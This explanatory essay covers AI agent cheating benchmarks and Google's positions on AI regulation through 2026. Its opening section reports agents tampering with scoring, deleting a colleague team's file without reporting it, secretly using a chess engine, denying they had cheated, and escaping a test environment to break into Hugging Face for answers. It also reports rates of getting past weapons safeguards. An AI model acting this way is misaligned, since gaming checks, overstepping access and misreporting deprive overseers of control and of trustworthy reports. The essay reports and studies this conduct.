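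Gray Swan, a security start-up, tests the models directly. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026, measures, among other things, how often AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) cheat on ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the method. Gray Swan tests each agent on 25 scenarios in 11 simulated settings and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary to finish the job. One agent, told to free up storage space, deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

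Gray Swan also measures how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against helping with chemical or biological weapons. Lower numbers are better throughout.

| Model | Cheating | Chemical safeguards broken | Biological safeguards broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | 5.7% | 6.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.9% |

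Other Google models cheated more often. Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, a higher rate than the 50.9% for Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's company. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

Google had published a much better figure of its own. Deutscher reported that Gemini 4 Carbon tried to cheat on only 0.4% of the questions in a coding test and never succeeded. This does not contradict Gray Swan's finding, because the model and the test were both different, but it shows why a company's own figure is hard to use by itself.

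Cheating rates depend heavily on the test. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found that 37.1% of 22 models' apparent successes on cybersecurity tasks involved cheating. Stern instructions cut the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more when told not to. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to show its own ability at chess, and it secretly used a chess program in all 20 games. When Hoang defined "your own ability" as relying on its own reasoning, it used the program in none of five games. Some of what testers count as cheating may therefore be a reasonable reading of a vague instruction. Vague instructions don't explain all of it, though. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reported that most of the five models in a British government test would not admit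 to cheating when asked.

Different faults can also produce the same average. An agent that always cheated in two of Gray Swan's 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 8.0%, the same as Neon, and so would an agent that cheated 8% of the time in every scenario. The first agent's fault would probably be easier to fix.

The scores are useful up to a point as evidence about a company. They show that low rates of cheating were achievable by late 2026, so Google can't say that Flash's behaviour was unavoidable for an AI agent. They also give buyers a way to compare safety, which Askell and colleagues thought necessary before companies could profit from caution. But a company with a low score isn't necessarily safe. According to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to look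 for the answers to the test.

A score also doesn't show what Google knew about Gemini 3.8 Flash when it released the model. Google may have found the cheating in its own tests and released the model anyway, which would be a failure of care in release, or its tests may have missed the cheating, which would be a failure of testing. Outsiders learned of the reviewers' warnings about Bard only because employees talked to reporters.

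## What "regulate well" meant, and what Google asked of governments

A law could have required Google to disclose what its reviewers found, and Pichai did say he wanted laws, writing that AI is "too important not to regulate, and too important not to regulate well". Nobody is in favour of regulating badly, but every bill has faults, so a person who accepts both halves of this line can support regulation in general while opposing each bill.

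The line can still be honest, since clumsy laws exist and people who worry about them need a way to say so. But lawmakers can't use it as guidance until the speaker describes a law that would be good enough. The best evidence of what Google meant is which laws it asked for, accepted and resisted.

### From 2019 to the pause letter

In 2019 Pichai warned against rushing into regulation. He thought AI was used in so many fields that governments should consider each one separately, and that existing rules might be enough in some.

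Pichai sounded firmer in January 2020. He wrote in the Financial Times that AI was "too important not to" regulate and that the only question was how. He thought the European Union's privacy law was a strong foundation and existing rules for medical devices were a good start, but self-driving cars would need new rules. The same day he gave a speech in Brussels, where the European Commission was considering a ban of up to five years on facial recognition in public places. He was open to a waiting period. Google had already decided not to sell general-purpose facial recognition, so a ban would have had little effect on its business.

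He was less receptive to a pause in March 2023, when an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter also asked for new regulators dedicated to AI. Pichai told Hard Fork that he didn't agree with all the details but thought the spirit of the letter was worth airing. By then he was using both halves of his line on regulation. He had become surer since 2019 that governments should regulate AI, but his view of how had hardly changed.

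### What Google asked for in May 2023

Google published a white paper on AI policy four days before Pichai's article. In his summary of it, *A policy agenda for responsible AI progress*, Kent Walker (2023), the company's president of global affairs, wrote that calls for a halt were "unlikely to be successful or effective" and risked "falling behind those who embrace its potential". Google was thus arguing from the need to keep up in a race in the same week that Pichai complained about people who saw only a race.

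Walker asked for "proportional, risk-based regulation", in which the rules get stricter as the possible harm grows. A program that screens job applicants would face more rules than one that recommends songs. He also wanted countries to align their policies, which would spare a company like Google from building a different product for each market. Pichai asked for much the same in his article, with more emphasis on the United States and Europe.

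Walker went further than Pichai in two ways. He accepted that some problems might need new institutions, and he suggested that governments explore trade controls on AI software that threatened security and on organisations that supported dangerous research. The trade controls are one of the few proposals in his summary that would have governments forbid something, and they would probably restrict others more than Google.

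He ended with Pichai's line about regulating well and gave three examples of governments taking the subject seriously. Singapore had a voluntary testing scheme, Britain was asking its existing regulators to apply general principles, and the American standards agency, NIST, had published voluntary guidance. None of these was a binding law on AI, and his examples did not include the EU's AI Act, which was going to be one.

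### One regulator or several

The international authority that OpenAI proposed on 22 May would oversee only AI projects above some threshold of capability or computing power. Earlier that month, Altman had also told Congress that a new American agency should license advanced AI.

Google told the Commerce Department on 12 June that it wanted a "hub-and-spoke approach" (quoted in Newsio's *Google challenges OpenAI's calls for government A.I. czar*, 2023) rather than a "Department of AI". NIST would be the hub and supply technical expertise, and the spokes would be the agencies that already supervise particular industries. A banking regulator, for example, would deal with AI that approves loans, and a medical regulator with AI that reads scans. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reported that in comments to the White House the following month, Google and IBM opposed a single AI "super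 regulator".

Google had some support from critics of the industry. Emily Bender, a prominent critic and a linguist at the University of Washington, wanted AI systems to be certified before deployment. But she thought the process should depend on what the system was for, and that existing agencies should keep their authority.

The plan had two weaknesses. NIST can't enforce anything, as the Washington Examiner's *A 'Department of AI'?* pointed out, so Congress would have had to give it new powers. Some dangers also aren't specific to one industry. If a general-purpose model can help someone make a weapon, the danger exists before any bank or hospital has bought it, and it isn't obvious which regulator would be responsible. OpenAI's proposal was aimed at this problem, while Google's mostly wasn't. But Walker told the Washington Post that he was "not opposed" to a new regulator that licensed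 large language models, so the two companies seem to have disagreed less than the headlines suggested.

### Google and the European rules

Pichai met Thierry Breton, the European commissioner for the internal market, on 24 May 2023. The AI Act might not apply in full for another three years. According to *'We can't afford to wait'* (Liboreiro, 2023), the two men agreed to work with other developers on a voluntary AI Pact to cover the interim. Breton mentioned labelling AI systems, but the details were unclear. The same day, Altman told Reuters that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act. Pichai looked very cooperative by comparison, although the pact he had agreed to had not yet been written.

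The pact took more than a year, and companies first signed it in September 2024, when the Act was in force but none of its duties applied yet. Google was one of more than 100 signatories, while Apple and Meta did not sign. The companies mainly promised to prepare for the Act, identify which systems it was likely to treat as high-risk, and teach staff about AI.

An existing privacy law, which Pichai had praised in 2020, affected Google more than the pact did. Google left out the EU when it opened Bard to most of the world in May 2023. It planned to launch there in June, but Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Google's handling of personal data under that law, said the company had not given it enough information. Google launched Bard in the EU in July, with clearer explanations for users and more control over their data.

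This is good evidence for Pichai's view that legislators need not start from scratch. The Irish regulator had no AI law to enforce, yet it delayed Bard and got changes to it. But the delay was about personal data, and privacy law gave the regulator little basis for asking whether Bard's advice on landing a plane could be fatal.

Google's lobbying on the AI Act was largely about which companies should have the strictest duties. TIME reported in 2023 that Google and Microsoft had argued for putting those duties on companies that use AI for something risky, rather than on those that build general-purpose models. Google had a point, since the builder of such a model can't foresee everything that customers will do with it. But a small company that buys access to Gemini can't inspect how Google trained it or repair a dangerous flaw, and Google's proposal would have moved much of the cost of compliance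 to its customers.

European lawmakers accepted only part of this. Under the final Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that describes one way to meet these duties. Meta refused to sign it. Google signed, but Walker said at the time that he still worried the Act and the code could slow AI in Europe, and he objected to anything that departed from EU copyright law, delayed approvals or exposed trade secrets.

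CCIA Europe, a trade group that includes Google, asked EU leaders in June 2025 to pause the Act's implementation. In November the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months. Signing a code doesn't rule out belonging to a group that wants to delay the law behind it, but doing both makes Google's position less clear.

### State laws and federal override

In the United States, the states moved first. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down. The state could have sued developers if they failed to take reasonable care and a disaster followed. LAist, a Los Angeles news site, listed Google among the large technology companies that opposed the bill and sent lawmakers long letters. The letters contained little about the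 bill's whistleblower protections, and Google declined to comment on them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. KQED's headline, *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, gives a fair idea of how it differed from SB 1047. New York's governor followed in December 2025, signing the RAISE Act after bringing it closer to California's law.

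Google wrote in its June 2026 white paper, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, that it had supported state legislation requiring safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting. That description fits both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but Google named neither and didn't say whether its support came before or after the bills were certain to pass.

In March 2025 Google also asked the federal government to "preempt a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development", meaning to override state laws on the most capable AI models with federal law. That November Pichai complained on Fox News about the more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures, and asked how American companies could cope with them all and still compete with China.

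Fifty different sets of state rules would be a nuisance, probably most of all for small companies. But Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI safety, so overriding the states then could have left no rules. Whether overriding state laws counts as regulating well depends almost entirely on what replaces them.

In its March 2025 comments, Google also urged the government to fight "restrictive foreign AI barriers" and preserve America's lead. It didn't name the EU, though the EU is probably the best-known candidate. Two years earlier, Pichai had described Europe as a partner in writing the rules.

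### A regulator that the industry pays for

In the 2026 white paper, Google finally explained in detail what good regulation would look like. It proposed a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO, which developers would fund and a federal agency would oversee. Its board would consist of independent directors and industry representatives. America already has similar bodies, including FINRA, which supervises stockbrokers.

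A company would have to join the FARO once it had developed a frontier model. At first, that could mean any model that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train, until experts had a better test based on what models can do. Each member would publish its own safety framework and hire auditors to check every year that it had followed the framework. Before releasing a substantially new model, it would attest to the FARO that it had followed the framework. Once the FARO had its own standards, auditors could check models against those.

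The order matters because an early audit, which Google calls "procedural", can only find that a company broke its own rules. A company could pass by promising two easy tests and running them, but fail if it promised twenty hard ones and skipped one. Members could also fix problems before the auditors finished a report, and the FARO would receive the reports in confidence. Secrecy is sensible for a description of a security hole, but the public would still have to trust someone else's account.

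Google kept to its 2023 view that existing laws can mostly regulate ordinary AI products, with some additions such as protections for children who use chatbots. It changed its mind about a specialised regulator only for the most powerful models, which the hub-and-spoke plan handled badly. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI governance plan draws the boundaries of what counts as harm* objected to this division, arguing that Google was helping to decide which harms deserve special attention and which look familiar.

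Pichai complained about race talk, but Google wrote in the white paper that the FARO's board would have to consider innovation and "speed to market in a global race" as well as safety.

In July, Demis Hassabis similarly suggested that companies first volunteer their models for testing at least 30 days before release, and that this testing could become compulsory once it had proved effective. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reported that Altman called the idea "thoughtful" and that Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed it, so the companies that had disagreed about regulators in 2023 now held fairly similar positions.

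Kahn was less sure about the model they had chosen. FINRA can label risky brokerages as "restricted" to warn investors. SLCG, a consulting firm, found that FINRA labeled none in the first year it had this power, although by SLCG's own analysis at least 13 deserved it.

### The White House accord

The White House was reportedly considering a body of this kind in July. On 29 September 2026 Pichai and other technology executives signed an accord there, a weaker step that CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) described as a set of voluntary safety standards. The companies promised internal controls, risk reviews, outside auditors and board scrutiny. President Trump said, "It's all self-regulating," and IANS's *Pichai backs White House AI safety accord* (2026) reported that the accord created no enforceable standards and no government regulator.

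Pichai called the moment "historic and consequential" and compared the new processes with the financial controls that large corporations use. The comparison helps the accord's critics more than it helps him. American law requires listed companies to have those controls and report on them, and an executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison. Breaking the accord carries no prison term or fine. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

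A few days later James Manyika told Bloomberg that AI was too important not to regulate. Kanchwala (2026), in *'We Think This Technology Is Too Important Not to Regulate'*, also quoted him as saying about competition in the industry, "It's a race to get it right," which is close to the main point of Pichai's article. Kanchwala's account doesn't include the half of Google's line about regulating well, but this may only reflect what she chose to quote, since Google had published the full line in June.

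The accord left the United States and Europe further apart than Pichai had hoped in 2023, at least in legal form, because the EU has a binding law and the United States has only a promise. The documents that companies have to produce are more alike. California, New York and the EU all expect the largest developers to explain how they handle catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, so Google can reuse much of what it writes for the EU in California. Google would also like other governments to automatically accept any model that the FARO had verified, which would align the rules mostly by having other countries adopt America's.

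### Whether Google wants rules for its own benefit

Carmi Levy, a technology analyst whom Kahn quoted, called Hassabis's proposal a "self-serving roadmap". Critics have made the same accusation against Google since 2023. It combines several claims, some better supported than others.

It starts from the claim that large companies can shape the rules, which is plainly true of Google. Pichai was discussing AI rules with a European commissioner the same week his article appeared, and Google's FARO would reserve board seats for the industry it would regulate.

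Critics say that large companies can afford rules that would ruin small ones. If an annual audit cost $5 million, it would take less than a hundredth of one percent of the $75 billion that Google planned to invest in 2025, but a quarter of the funds of a start-up with $20 million. This is a serious objection to licensing every AI developer, and the Washington Examiner reported that opponents of a single agency thought it would strengthen the leading companies. The objection is weaker against Google's proposals than against OpenAI's early ones, because Google argued against a single agency in 2023 and its FARO would cover only developers of frontier models, which a start-up with $20 million can't train. A mid-sized company close to the threshold might still have reason to complain.

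The next claim is that Google asks for rules that suit it. A lot of evidence supports this. Google wanted its customers to carry the heaviest duties under the AI Act, and in 2026 it suggested that Congress require "watermarks like SynthID", its own technology. But requiring watermarks might well be good for the public too.

A rule can help Google and everyone else at once, so Google's support for regulation doesn't show that it is merely protecting itself. A company also has good reason to want rules that burden it, because if it slows down alone, a less careful rival may take its customers, as in the earlier example of two firms deciding whether to test.

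But this reply only works for rules that also bind the rival. It supports the duties in the AI Act and would support a FARO with compulsory membership and its own standards. It does not support the accord, which a company can ignore whenever a competitor gets ahead. It also counts against overriding state laws before there is a federal law to replace them.

So the timing of compulsory rules matters more than Google's motives. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now runs a safety research organisation, accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary rules, but Kahn quoted him as saying that "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory ones. Google's white paper puts compulsory audits of the models themselves in "the longer term" and gives no date. *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026) calls the audits that the new body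 would verify "voluntary".
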